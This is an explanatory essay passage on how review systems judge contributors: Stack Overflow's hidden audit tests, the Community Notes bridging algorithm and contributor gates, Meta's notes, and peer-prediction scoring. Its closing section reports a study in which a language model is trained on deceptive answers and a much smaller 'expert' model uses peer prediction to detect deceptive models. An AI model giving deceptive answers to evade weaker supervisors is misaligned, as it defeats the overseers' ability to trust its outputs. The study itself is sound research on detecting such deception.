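Random words are also unlike most bad edits. Shanto and colleagues studied 690 rejected edits and found that 36 percent only made minor formatting changes. Another 20 percent misused the edit, for example to ask a question or add a comment, and 26 percent were wrong or harmful. Some harmful edits are tiny. In its guidance for companies that use its software privately, Stack Overflow warns that changing == to = in C++ code can have a dramatic effect. A reviewer can reject random words without knowing any C++, but needs to know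 some to spot that change.

A reviewer could exploit this difference by using a language model. Shanto and colleagues gave three models 500 edits, half of which reviewers had rejected. GPT-4o was the best at finding the rejected edits, and it identified only 31 percent of them. These are older models, and they could not see the editors' records. But GPT-4o would have little trouble spotting random words, so a reviewer who copied its answers could keep passing the tests while approving most of the edits that people had rejected.

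### Tests with the wrong answer

Software chooses the other tests based on past votes, which can be misleading. Visitors sometimes upvote a question that breaks the site's rules, and the software may then treat it as a good example. Some people downvote an acceptable answer because they disagree with it. Because the tests are disguised, a reviewer may also look up a question, find a popular older one with the same wording and report a duplicate, without realising that they are the same question.

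Some reviewers failed because they were careful. One opened the full page, saw that the site had already deleted the answer and chose "no action needed", which was the wrong response. Another opened the menu of reasons for closing a question, to see what other people had picked, and failed before casting a vote.

This second case started an argument. One user said reviewers should not look at each other's choices, because several votes add little if everyone copies the first. Another replied that a reviewer has to see the suggested original before deciding whether a question is a duplicate. Both were right, and the software could have accommodated both points by waiting for the reviewer to vote.

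In *Review audits and I understand button*, a user describes failing two tests after spending several minutes on each question. The user could only click "I understand" in response, and wanted a way to report that the test itself was flawed. In *Why did I fail this review audit*, a user complains about a test that seemed to require an upvote, although voting is a matter of opinion.

The company has maintained that automatic selection is imperfect but necessary, and that an occasional failure does no harm. Moderators can shorten or lift a suspension caused by bad tests. Reviewers can report a bad test on the site's discussion pages, and other users can then vote on the post so that the software stops using it as a test.

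In December 2018, Stack Overflow also tightened the rules for using deleted spam as a test in two queues. A post now qualifies only if the site deleted it after four ordinary users, or one moderator, had flagged it as spam. In 2020, Lisa Park, then at the company, reported that suspension messages varied so much in detail that people had trouble learning what they had done wrong. That November, the company published nine new help pages after asking reviewers and moderators to comment on drafts.

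Stack Overflow had also found that reviewers could easily misread the instructions for each queue, and that new reviewers without guidance gave inconsistent reviews and risked suspension. So the tests probably caught confused reviewers as well as careless ones. Some users proposed giving new reviewers practice tests, chosen by moderators, with explanations and no penalties. This would suit confused reviewers better than suspension.

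Bad tests can also drive good reviewers away. In 2014, one user quit reviewing because the one or two failure messages a day felt condescending and the work had no reward. Someone with a review obligation can't quit as easily as a volunteer, and they might lose their own submission because of a wrong test. Hidden tests for obligatory reviews would therefore need more reliable answers than Stack Overflow's, or milder penalties.

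### Whether suspended reviewers improve

The most favourable evidence is an April 2014 account by someone who had watched the queues since before the tests began. This observer reported that reviewers approved spam, and even upvoted it, in the month or so between the introduction of badges and the first tests. After the tests began, nearly everyone who had been gaming the system stopped reviewing or reformed. People who had approved everything came back from suspensions as good reviewers, and only a handful kept misbehaving.

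This is an informed impression, without figures on how people reviewed before and after a suspension. Some of those who seemed to reform may only have learned to recognise the tests. Finding out would require checking a sample of their ordinary reviews from before and after suspension. Outside researchers cannot easily do this because only moderators and employees can see the full test results.

Tests seem to work less well on people who read the posts but judge them badly. Seth Johnson argued in 2017 that tests stop reviewers who choose the same action every time, but that moderators have very few tools for dealing with reviewers who consistently judge badly.

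There is little evidence about how accurate reviewers are in general. Shanto and colleagues found that reviewers often reached different decisions on similar edits, especially minor changes to formatting. Reviewers also accepted 66 percent of edits from people with up to 200 reputation points, but 94 percent from people with 1,201 to 1,400. Newcomers may propose worse edits, or reviewers may trust them less. Showing reviewers the same edits under different names would help separate these explanations, but the study could not do this because it relied on past decisions.

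### Choosing better tests

A hidden test needs a right answer that the organisers already know, and it has to look like the other items in the queue. These requirements conflict because the items with the most certain answers, blatant spam and nonsense, are also the easiest to judge. Stack Overflow's 2018 change made its spam tests fairer, but probably also easier.

Some Stack Overflow moderators wanted to choose tests by hand. They would have picked posts that reviewers often misjudge despite a clear right answer, and shown the same posts to many reviewers to save work. But reviewers can share the answers to tests that stay in use for a long time, so someone would have to keep finding new ones.

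The expected answers to these tests can also go out of date. Stack Overflow bases its tests for closing questions on past decisions, some of which closed questions because they asked for opinions. The site now accepts such questions, so a reviewer who applied the current rules could fail a test based on the old ones, unless the company has removed it.

Even good tests take a long time to measure a reviewer's judgment. If 5 percent of items are tests, a reviewer has to review about 400 items to take 20 tests. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time would pass 18 on average, and someone who is right 80 percent of the time would pass 16, but luck often moves a score by one or two. Tests can therefore expose a robo-reviewer within a few days, but telling a good reviewer from a mediocre one may take months. Tests also require a known right answer, which is why Community Notes scores its raters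 by how well they agree with others.

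## How Community Notes turns ratings into a verdict

No answer key exists for a new note about recent news, so Community Notes relies on agreement between raters. X promises to show a note if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful, and an open-source program determines whether they have.

### From proposal to status

Once a contributor has proposed a note, usually citing a source, others rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The note always has one of three statuses:

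- **Needs More Ratings:** Every note starts here and stays here unless its ratings produce a clear result. Only contributors can see it.
- **Currently Rated Helpful:** X shows the note to everyone, beneath the post.
- **Currently Rated Not Helpful:** Contributors have turned the note down, and X does not show it to other users.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to get the status "helpful" and five to get "not helpful".

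The program recalculates the scores every hour. When a note first qualifies as helpful, X waits at least 30 minutes before showing it, to collect more ratings. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a second program predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. A note can still lose that status after X shows it, but X normally makes the status final once the note is two weeks old.

### The bridging algorithm

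A simple average of the ratings would favour whichever side had more raters. The bridging algorithm tries to separate a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. It predicts each rating as the sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- **μ** is a constant that reflects how generously contributors rate overall.
- **i_u** is the rater term, which is high for people who call most notes helpful. Their praise therefore counts for less.
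- **i_n** is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else. This is the note's score.
- **f_u × f_n** is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number. If both have the same sign, the product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. If the signs differ, it predicts a lower one.

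The program infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, by looking for values that make its predictions fit. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still places everyone on a single axis, to avoid mistaking random patterns for real ones, and that X expects to add more axes as its data grow. Because the axis mostly captures political differences, a note about a football match could appear to have support from both left and right when all its supporters follow the same club.

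Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have a viewpoint of −1, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. All 80 people on the larger side rate Note A helpful, and all 20 on the smaller side rate it not helpful. The model fits these ratings exactly if

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.3, and f_n is then 0.5. On each side, half the people rate Note B helpful and half rate it somewhat helpful, so both sides average 0.75. That gives i_n = 0.55 and f_n = 0.

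| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the larger side | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the smaller side | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating overall | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's score (i_n) | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Note A has a higher average rating than Note B but a lower score, because its viewpoint accounts for much of its support. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the main cut-offs as 0.40 or more for helpful and −0.08 or less for not helpful. Under these cut-offs, Note B would be rated helpful and Note A would stay undecided.

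### Why a note has to reach 0.40

The figure of 0.40 means nothing outside this model, and it is harder to reach than the example suggests. The program does not simply fit the ratings as closely as it can. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of each term:

Σ(rating − prediction)² + 0.15(μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on the note's score is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so when either could explain a note's support, the model attributes most of that support to viewpoint.

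The penalty also makes the threshold depend on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If k people have rated a note, then

score = average excess × k / (k + 8.97)

The excess is the amount by which a rating is higher than the model would predict from the other three parts. To reach 0.40, a note needs the following average excess:

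| Number of ratings | Average excess needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

The baseline in the example is 0.2, so even a rating of 1 exceeds it by only 0.8 before allowing for viewpoint. A note with ten ratings would therefore need almost unanimous praise to pass. This protects against notes that look good by chance after a few early ratings, and against small groups of allies. With 100 ratings the penalties matter much less. They reduce Note A's score to about 0.27 and Note B's to about 0.48, so Note B still passes.

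Under this method, a favourable rating can count against a note. Suppose the model already predicts that a generous rater will give a note 0.7. If that person rates it helpful, the rating exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, less than the 0.40 the note needs to average. A note that has only just qualified could therefore lose its helpful status.

### What X has added since

The core model is now one part of a larger system. A note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps out notes that appeal strongly to one side. The program scores notes twice, and the second round leaves out raters with poor records. An older version of the rules, X's *Contributor helpfulness scores*, required people to have at least ten ratings and a score of 0.66. That score was based mainly on how often their early ratings had matched the final verdict.

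X has added another way for a note to become not helpful, so the two sides can now agree to reject a note as well as to approve one. At least three raters on each side must have rated the note, neither side's average can be above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages must be 0.3 or less.

X made its largest recent change in November 2025, when it added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which runs after the core model and can approve notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte built an approximate copy of the core model and found that only 59 percent of the notes X published between then and August 2026 met both of the core model's main conditions. Some of the gap comes from errors in the copy, but the core model's formula alone clearly no longer determines which notes X shows.

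Outsiders can check the system because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) describes a rerun of the algorithm that gave 99.7 percent of notes the same status X had given them. This is good evidence that X was applying its published rules at the time, but the rerun did not test whether those rules pick out accurate notes.

### What agreement shows

If people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, loyalty to one side is an unlikely explanation. Both sides can still be wrong, especially about something few people on either side understand. Raters also judge helpfulness, which is not the same as truth. They may reject an accurate note because the post was obviously a joke, or approve a weak one because it is clear and polite.

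John Ayers and colleagues at the University of California San Diego published the best-known test of the notes' accuracy in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. They found 657 notes attached to posts about COVID-19 vaccines during the year from December 2022, The Washington Times (2024) reported. They took a random sample of 205, and their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97.5 percent of these notes entirely accurate, 2 percent partly accurate and 0.5 percent inaccurate.

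Chance could have moved the result by only a few points, so displayed notes on this subject were very probably at least 94 percent accurate. It is less clear how far the result applies to other subjects. Doctors can check a claim about vaccine side effects against a large body of research, but no such research exists for an hour-old video from a war zone. The sample also included only displayed notes, so it can't be used to estimate how many accurate notes X never displayed.

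A later study of health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It used AI models to check whether notes used relevant evidence, reported it correctly and helped the reader. Of the human-written notes that contributors had rated helpful, only 73 percent passed all three checks. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Some of the other 27 percent may still have been accurate, since a note could also fail for irrelevant evidence or for being unhelpful, and the AI judges make mistakes. Doctors' reviews of the notes are better evidence on accuracy, but they covered only vaccine notes.

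Most raters come across a note because the post appeared in their feed, so they may already care about the subject. To collect ratings that are less open to this bias, X also shows some notes to people at random. Laprevotte counted the helpful and not-helpful ratings these people gave to notes that X published, and found that 91 percent were helpful. The approval evidently extends beyond the people who chose to rate, although these ratings still measure approval rather than factual accuracy.

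### Notes that never reach a verdict

X displays only about a tenth of proposed notes. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied all 1.76 million notes in X's published data from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that over 90 percent never reached the public (reported in Fortune, 2025). In Laprevotte's more recent data, which also include notes written by AI, 10.7 percent were displayed.

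Most of the other notes are undecided rather than rejected. Of 30,791 English-language health notes that Wu and colleagues examined, 87.9 percent never left the status Needs More Ratings. This has two main causes, and extra raters would help with only one.

Many notes get too few ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte found that, of about 530,000 undecided notes that met every other condition of the core model, a third would have reached 0.40 if they had kept getting ratings as good as those they already had. But 69 percent of those at least six months old received no more ratings from established raters after the third day.

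Other notes have plenty of ratings, but their raters disagree. Miller and colleagues report that among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4 percent were judged helpful and 9.0 percent not helpful. The remaining four fifths were undecided. A review obligation could bring ratings to neglected notes, but it would not make people agree about notes that already have plenty.

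The system also uses many ratings for each note it displays. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings, up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes at some point, so contributors gave about 800 ratings for every note displayed. More than three quarters of the ratings went to notes that X never showed. Those ratings still had some use, because they kept bad notes hidden and helped the program learn the raters' viewpoints.

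### The delay

Notes that do appear often come too late to reach most readers. ISD, a research organisation that studies online extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. It reported the figure in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Research that Laprevotte cites suggests that about 80 percent of a post's engagement happens before its note becomes visible.

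Wu and colleagues divided the delay for health notes into two parts. The median time from the post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the first verdict took another 7.2 hours. More raters could reduce only the second wait, which was usually the shorter one but lasted more than three days for the slowest tenth of notes.

### Divisive subjects

Requiring agreement between opposing sides works least well on the subjects that divide them. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. This happened more often to notes on posts about politics or health, and less often to notes on science or the economy.

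Displaying a note seems to set off some of the disagreement. Ratings arrived 39 percent faster immediately after a note appeared. People who usually agreed with the note's writer rated it more favourably than before, while those who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. The second group gave only 8 percent of the ratings in the hours around a note's appearance. But when Chuai and colleagues removed that group's later ratings and ran the algorithm again, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

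Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of partisan or strategic rating, not because they are bad. They have some support for this, since opposing raters were also hostile to notes that cited high-quality sources. But they did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate, and a note can misuse a good source. Some opposing raters may have spotted real faults that the writer's allies missed. The data also end before X refined its program for predicting which notes will lose helpful status, so fewer notes may disappear now.

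ISD suspects that the weakness on divisive subjects is partly why people trust Community Notes. If X displayed more notes on controversial posts, more people would see notes they thought were unfair, and trust might fall. ISD calls this the "paradox of consensus".

### False notes shown and true notes withheld

Community Notes can display a false note or fail to display a true one. The vaccine study measured only the first kind of mistake.

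Suppose people propose 1,000 notes, of which 600 are accurate. If X displays 100 notes and 97 are accurate, then 97 percent of the notes readers see will be accurate, but they will never see 503 of the 600 accurate notes, or 84 percent. The figure of 600 is invented, and the real one can't be found in the studies of undecided notes, because they counted ratings and did not check facts.

The system's designers chose to risk withholding true notes rather than show false ones. *Community Notes by X* quotes their original 2022 paper, which gives avoiding false positives priority over avoiding false negatives. A false note appears to have X's endorsement and may damage trust in all the others, whereas withholding a note leaves the post unchanged. However, withholding a true note can let a misleading post spread further. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of misleading posts fell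 by 46 percent once a note appeared.

Both kinds of mistake may be visible in *Fact-check?* (2026), which covers 19,042 posts that people had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. X displayed a note on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 percent of those it judged accurate. Grok may have been wrong about some of the posts in the second group that had notes.

X could display more notes by accepting weaker evidence. Laprevotte tested a rule that approves a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X had already published, based on eight measures. These include how much support and opposition the note has on each side. If X had added the rule to its present system, it would have displayed 39 percent more notes. When both systems approved a note, the new rule typically did so about an hour sooner.

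The randomly chosen raters found the extra notes 86 percent helpful, compared with 91 percent for X's own. When Laprevotte delayed the decision until X would have fixed a note's status, the rule added fewer notes, but these were as popular as X's. With that delay, however, the notes would miss most readers. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note displayed.

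An AI developer might balance reliability against coverage differently. To build a small, reliable set of examples for testing a model, a developer could use only the notes with a helpful or not-helpful verdict, though most proposed notes would then go unused. For training, this would leave out many of the divisive cases where a model most needs guidance. The reward model that Li and colleagues propose would avoid some of this loss because it would learn from individual ratings, whether or not the two sides agree.

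## Earning the right to write by rating others

Community Notes also uses its verdicts on notes to judge the people who rated them. New contributors cannot write notes until enough of their ratings have matched those verdicts. This review gate relies on agreement scoring, which scores raters by how well their ratings match other people's.

### How contributors reach five points

New contributors can rate notes as soon as they join, but must raise their Rating Impact from zero to 5 before they can write notes. According to the official guide, as quoted by Social Media Today, a contributor's score rises when they rate a note before it has a verdict and the note later gets the verdict they chose. It falls when the note gets the opposite verdict.

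A rating therefore earns nothing if the note never reaches a verdict. Miller and colleagues found that even among human-written notes with enough ratings, only about a fifth reach one. Suppose each match adds one point, each opposite rating subtracts one, and a newcomer matches the verdict 80 percent of the time. The newcomer would gain an average of 0.6 points per verdict, or about 0.12 per note rated, and would have to rate about 43 notes to reach 5 points.

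Careless raters could also earn the right to write. The queue that Community Notes offers raters favours authors with good records and notes that the first raters liked. If four fifths of the verdicts on those notes were "helpful", someone who marked everything helpful without reading it would gain points as fast as the careful newcomer. Because the score is a running total, one lucky streak is enough, and even someone who tossed a coin for each rating would have about a 60 percent chance of reaching 5 at some point in their first 100 verdicts.

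X has a partial defence in the separate score that decides whose ratings count in the second round of scoring. In the older version of its rules, X calculated that score as

(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of eligible ratings a contributor has made, s is the number that matched the verdict, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes they called helpful. Someone with 18 matches out of 20 scores 0.9. If they also called one abusive note helpful, their score drops to 0.4, well below the required 0.66. The penalty catches people who approve everything, but only if they come across an abusive note.

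### Why only early ratings count

A rating earns points toward the right to write only if the rater submits it before the note has its verdict. Otherwise, a newcomer could copy the verdicts on a few settled notes and start writing within minutes.

The older rules for the second-round score also required a rating to come within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X published all the ratings after that and anyone could have used them to predict the note's status. X also wanted to reward people for rating quickly, since a note is most useful while its post is still spreading. Late ratings still helped to decide a note's status but didn't count toward the rater's score. If a note switched from helpful to not helpful, or the reverse, ratings made before the latest switch were eligible.

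Late ratings would be weaker evidence of a person's judgment even if nobody copied on purpose. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings became more favourable on average once X displayed a note. The display may have swayed raters or brought in ones who were easier to please.

The time limit prevents contributors from copying a verdict, but they can still try to guess it.

### Whether the gate improved the notes

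When Twitter introduced the gate in September 2022, it also planned to admit larger groups of contributors more often. It promised to monitor whether this expansion affected the quality or frequency of contributions, but made no such promise about the gate. On 21 December it announced that the gate had "increased average note quality so much" that it would now apply to everyone, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022). People who had joined before September could keep writing if they had a Rating Impact of 5 or a Writing Impact (which depends on how others rate their notes) of at least 1, while the rest had to earn back the ability to write.

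The announcement gave no figures, including how many people had stopped writing, and did not define quality. Newcomers might have learned what a good note looks like by rating others' notes. The requirement might also have kept out people who would have written bad notes, or discouraged anyone unwilling to rate dozens of notes first. These possibilities have very different consequences for a community short of notes.

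*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent comparison of the months before and after 1 October 2022. The share of posts whose first note eventually became helpful rose from 6 to 13 percent on controversial topics and from 6 to 20 percent on others. This fits the company's claim, but Twitter also relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about that time, so more notes would have qualified anyway.

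Contributors earn the right to write notes by passing a test on rating them, but writing is a different skill. Twitter therefore kept a second check on writers. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, contributors lose the ability to write if at least three of their last five notes end up rated not helpful.

### Pressure to agree

Agreement scoring may encourage people to rate as they expect others to. Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the viewpoints that the bridging algorithm assigns to raters. After people had to earn the right to write, the share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. The share of ratings that raters on the smaller side gave to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.

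The scoring rule would encourage the second change. Divisive notes rarely reach a verdict, so raters trying to earn points would do better to rate other notes. Rating divisive notes is therefore the least rewarding, although a bridging algorithm needs those ratings most.

The evidence that individuals changed their ratings is harder to interpret. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note suited their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues see this as conformity, but people who judge notes fairly would also follow their own side less. These raters had also joined before the gate, which applied only to newcomers until 21 December. The data end on 1 January, so for most of the period they did not need a good score to write. Twitter was also admitting more contributors and showing notes to more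 people during those months.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a model of what would happen if raters did conform. Each rater reports a mixture of their own opinion and the verdict they expect:

report = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

The weight ρ is 1 for someone who ignores what others will think, and it falls as a note becomes more controversial. A rater who privately scores a note 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and weights the two equally will report 0.5. Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that when raters behave this way, the algorithm gets some notes' scores wrong no matter how many people rate them, because the raters share an expectation about the outcome.

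Their alternative is to judge raters by how predictable they are. The program first estimates each person's generosity and viewpoint, then measures how far their ratings stray from what those estimates predict. People whose ratings stray less get more weight, even if they usually disagree with the verdict. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 percent and the mean error by 6 percent.

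A consistent dissenter would keep their influence under this method, but a robo-reviewer who marks every note helpful is also very predictable, and could get more weight than a careful person whose opinions vary. A method that predicts ratings well may also fail to identify accurate notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether their rule would change how people rate.

### Meta's ten ratings

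Meta started its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025. It first used X's open-source algorithm, then switched to one that measures helpfulness and consensus separately before combining them, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

The rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, as updated in September 2026, require contributors to submit ten ratings before any of their ratings count. The requirement resembles X's gate, but its purpose is to give Meta the rating history it needs to work out whom a contributor usually disagrees with. Any ten ratings qualify, and they do not unlock writing, which is open to any contributor. Someone could rate ten notes at random and then influence which notes appear, although the random ratings would make it hard for Meta to place that person on either side of a disagreement.

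Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025) reports that Meta began a test in September 2025 that let anyone rate a note. Under Meta's rules a year later, likes and dislikes from the public had no effect on whether a note appeared, and Meta used them only as feedback for improving the system.

At the time of the test, more than 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, roughly one for every five people, and Meta had published 6 percent of them. So letting people write without first earning the right did not produce a flood of notes, though the programme was only a few months old. The Oversight Board has said Meta's protections against people who game the system still need checking against data on how notes work in practice.

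### Why it can pay to hide a fault

Agreement scoring can mislead raters even when they aren't partisan. Suppose raters check 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty, and each rater judges any item correctly 80 percent of the time. Each rater earns a point for matching one other rater.

A rater will see a fault in 80 of the faulty items and, by mistake, in 180 of the 900 good ones. That makes 260 items, most of them fine. A second rater would report a fault in 64 of the 80 and 36 of the 180, or 100 in all. Someone who sees a fault should therefore expect the second rater to report one 38.5 percent of the time (100 ÷ 260). Calling the item fine would match the second rater's report 61.5 percent of the time.

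Two honest raters agree on 680 of the 1,000 items, while a rater who marks every item as fine without looking agrees with an honest rater on 740. If every rater does this, they agree on all 1,000 items and report no faults.

Comparing each rater with a large panel doesn't solve this. Even if the panel were always right, 69 percent of the items in which one rater sees a fault would be fine. The rater's best guess about any item that seems faulty would therefore be "fine", but if the rater reported that guess each time, the organisers would lose 260 warnings that cover 80 of the 100 faults.

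With raters like these, honest rating is the better strategy only if the share of faulty items is higher than the raters' error rate, here 20 percent. Community Notes is fairly safe because its verdicts on human-written notes are split almost evenly between helpful and not helpful, although the notes in the rating queue may be less balanced. A developer checking a good chatbot would be in a much worse position, since most of the chatbot's answers would be fine.

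### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Peer prediction is a family of rules that score raters on agreement and are designed to give honest ratings the highest score. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. Under some early versions, raters could still score higher by all giving the same answer every time. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh removed that incentive by using each person's ratings of several items.

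In the simplest version, the organisers secretly pair each rater with a partner and calculate the score for an item in two steps:

1. They add a point if the rater and the partner gave the same answer on that item.
2. They pick a second item that only the rater judged and a third that only the partner judged, and subtract a point if the answers on those two match.

The second and third items are unrelated, so matching answers there reflect only the raters' habits. Two people who call everything fine gain a point in the first step and lose it in the second, which leaves them at zero, and two people who answer at random also average zero.

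Every rating counts once in the first step and once, for a different item, in the second. Its total value is therefore the chance that it matches the partner's answer on the same item, minus the chance that it matches their answer on an unrelated one. An honest partner in the example reports a fault in 26 percent of all items, which gives these values:

| What the rater sees | What they report | Chance of a match on the same item | Chance of a match on an unrelated item | Value |
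|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | A fault | 0.385 | 0.26 | +0.125 |
| A fault | Fine | 0.615 | 0.74 | −0.125 |
| No fault | Fine | 0.784 | 0.74 | +0.044 |
| No fault | A fault | 0.216 | 0.26 | −0.044 |

Raters now do better by being honest in both cases. Reporting a fault earns more than reporting that an item is fine, because two people are unlikely to report the same fault by chance. An honest rater averages 0.065 points per item, and someone who calls everything fine averages zero.

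Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone else works hard and reports honestly, each rater does best by doing the same, and that no rater earns more under any other stable pattern of behaviour. Both results hold even when some raters are better than others and the organisers don't know who is better. But the proofs assume that there are only two possible answers, that raters don't know who their partners are, and that raters who make an effort do better than chance, while those who make none can only guess at random.

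### Raters who agree on the wrong thing

People can see at a glance whether an answer is long, confident or badly spelled, without making an effort to judge it. Suppose 26 percent of the items contain a spelling mistake, which has nothing to do with whether they are faulty, and everyone reports a fault in exactly those. They always agree on the same item and agree on unrelated ones 61.5 percent of the time, so each earns 0.385 points per item, six times what they would earn by rating honestly.

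Raters can slip into judging by spelling without anyone organising it. Once most of them have, a newcomer who reads carefully will match them no more often than chance and score about zero, as would a lone spelling-checker among careful readers. Peer prediction can therefore sustain lazy rating as well as honest rating.

Honest rating may also pay too little to be worth the effort. If faults make up a share π of the items, and the rater and partner are right with probabilities p and q, the average honest score is

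2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × π × (1 − π)

When p and q are both 0.8 and a tenth of items are faulty, this gives 0.065. (The last line of Dasgupta and Ghosh's derivation, for equally accurate raters, omits the 2, but this doesn't affect their argument.) If the partner is right 60 percent of the time, the careful rater's score falls to 0.022. If one item in 100 is faulty, two careful raters score 0.007 each.

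Dasgupta and Ghosh would multiply the scores by a number large enough to make up for the effort of rating. A full point would have to be worth more than 15 times the effort of judging one item when a tenth of the items are faulty, and more than 140 times when one in 100 is. The score for a single item is also mostly luck. In the simplest version, an honest rater in the example would need to judge several hundred items before their average was clearly above zero. That might work for a full-time rater, but someone who owes five reviews would never get a meaningful score.

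People who must rate others' work to earn the right to write may try hard only until they have earned it. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit David Evans of Udacity, an online course company, with raising the concern that students who grade one another's work may do their best on the trial assignments that qualify them as graders, then take less care over the real ones. On Community Notes, contributors who have reached a Rating Impact of 5 can keep writing notes without rating any more.

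Harder notes may also be less worth rating for people who want points. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), a study of effort aversion among Community Notes raters, found that when a post's claim seemed harder to check, raters more often complained that the note missed key points, but were no more likely to call it incorrect or badly sourced. The study's explanation is that such claims are difficult to rebut completely in a short note. If these notes are also less likely to reach a verdict, a contributor who wants points would do better to skip them.

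### Combining peer prediction with hidden tests

Dasgupta and Ghosh's results suggest one reason to add hidden tests. If each item has even a small probability of going to a trusted person who judges it honestly and better than chance, full effort and honesty become essentially the only stable behaviour. The organisers don't need to know who the trusted people are. A hidden test works similarly, but uses a known right answer instead of a trusted person's judgment.

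A small chance of being paired with a trusted rater is not enough once the other raters share a shortcut. In the spelling example, a careful rater earns 0.065 when the partner is trusted and nothing otherwise, while a rater who checks only spelling earns nothing when the partner is trusted and 0.385 otherwise. Careful reading therefore earns more only if more than 86 percent of partners are trusted, and with that many trusted raters the organisers would have little need for others.

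Scoring people on the tests alone would avoid this, because judging by spelling would earn nothing. Yuqing Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) cites a paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", which is about motivating raters when organisers know only some of the right answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, considered inserting items with known answers and concluded that it would waste a great deal of effort, because motivating people would take too many tests.

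Which side of the disagreement is right depends largely on whether raters share a shortcut. If they do, scoring them by agreement can reward the shortcut, so hidden tests should count for most of the score. Otherwise, agreement scoring makes better use of people's time, because every rating contributes to the score, not just the few that are tests.

Organisers could use the tests to find out which situation they are in by choosing items where the likely shortcuts fail, such as a polished answer that is wrong and a clumsy one that is right. Raters who did well could then move to agreement scoring for the rest of their work. Stack Overflow's made-up edits would not work for this, because raters can reject random words at a glance.

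### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have recently applied peer prediction to AI models, scoring their answers in much the same way. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer the same question and used a separate model, the "expert", to compare the answers. The expert first estimates how likely one model is to give its answer. It then sees another model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is

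log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

If the second answer raises the estimate from 20 to 40 percent, its author earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10 percent, the author loses the same amount. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the subtraction removes whatever the expert could have predicted anyway. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

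Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, using the known answers only to measure the results. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer prediction to tell better answers from worse ones, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

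Peer prediction was also better at identifying deceptive models much larger than the model evaluating them. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. A full run of peer prediction takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for direct judging.

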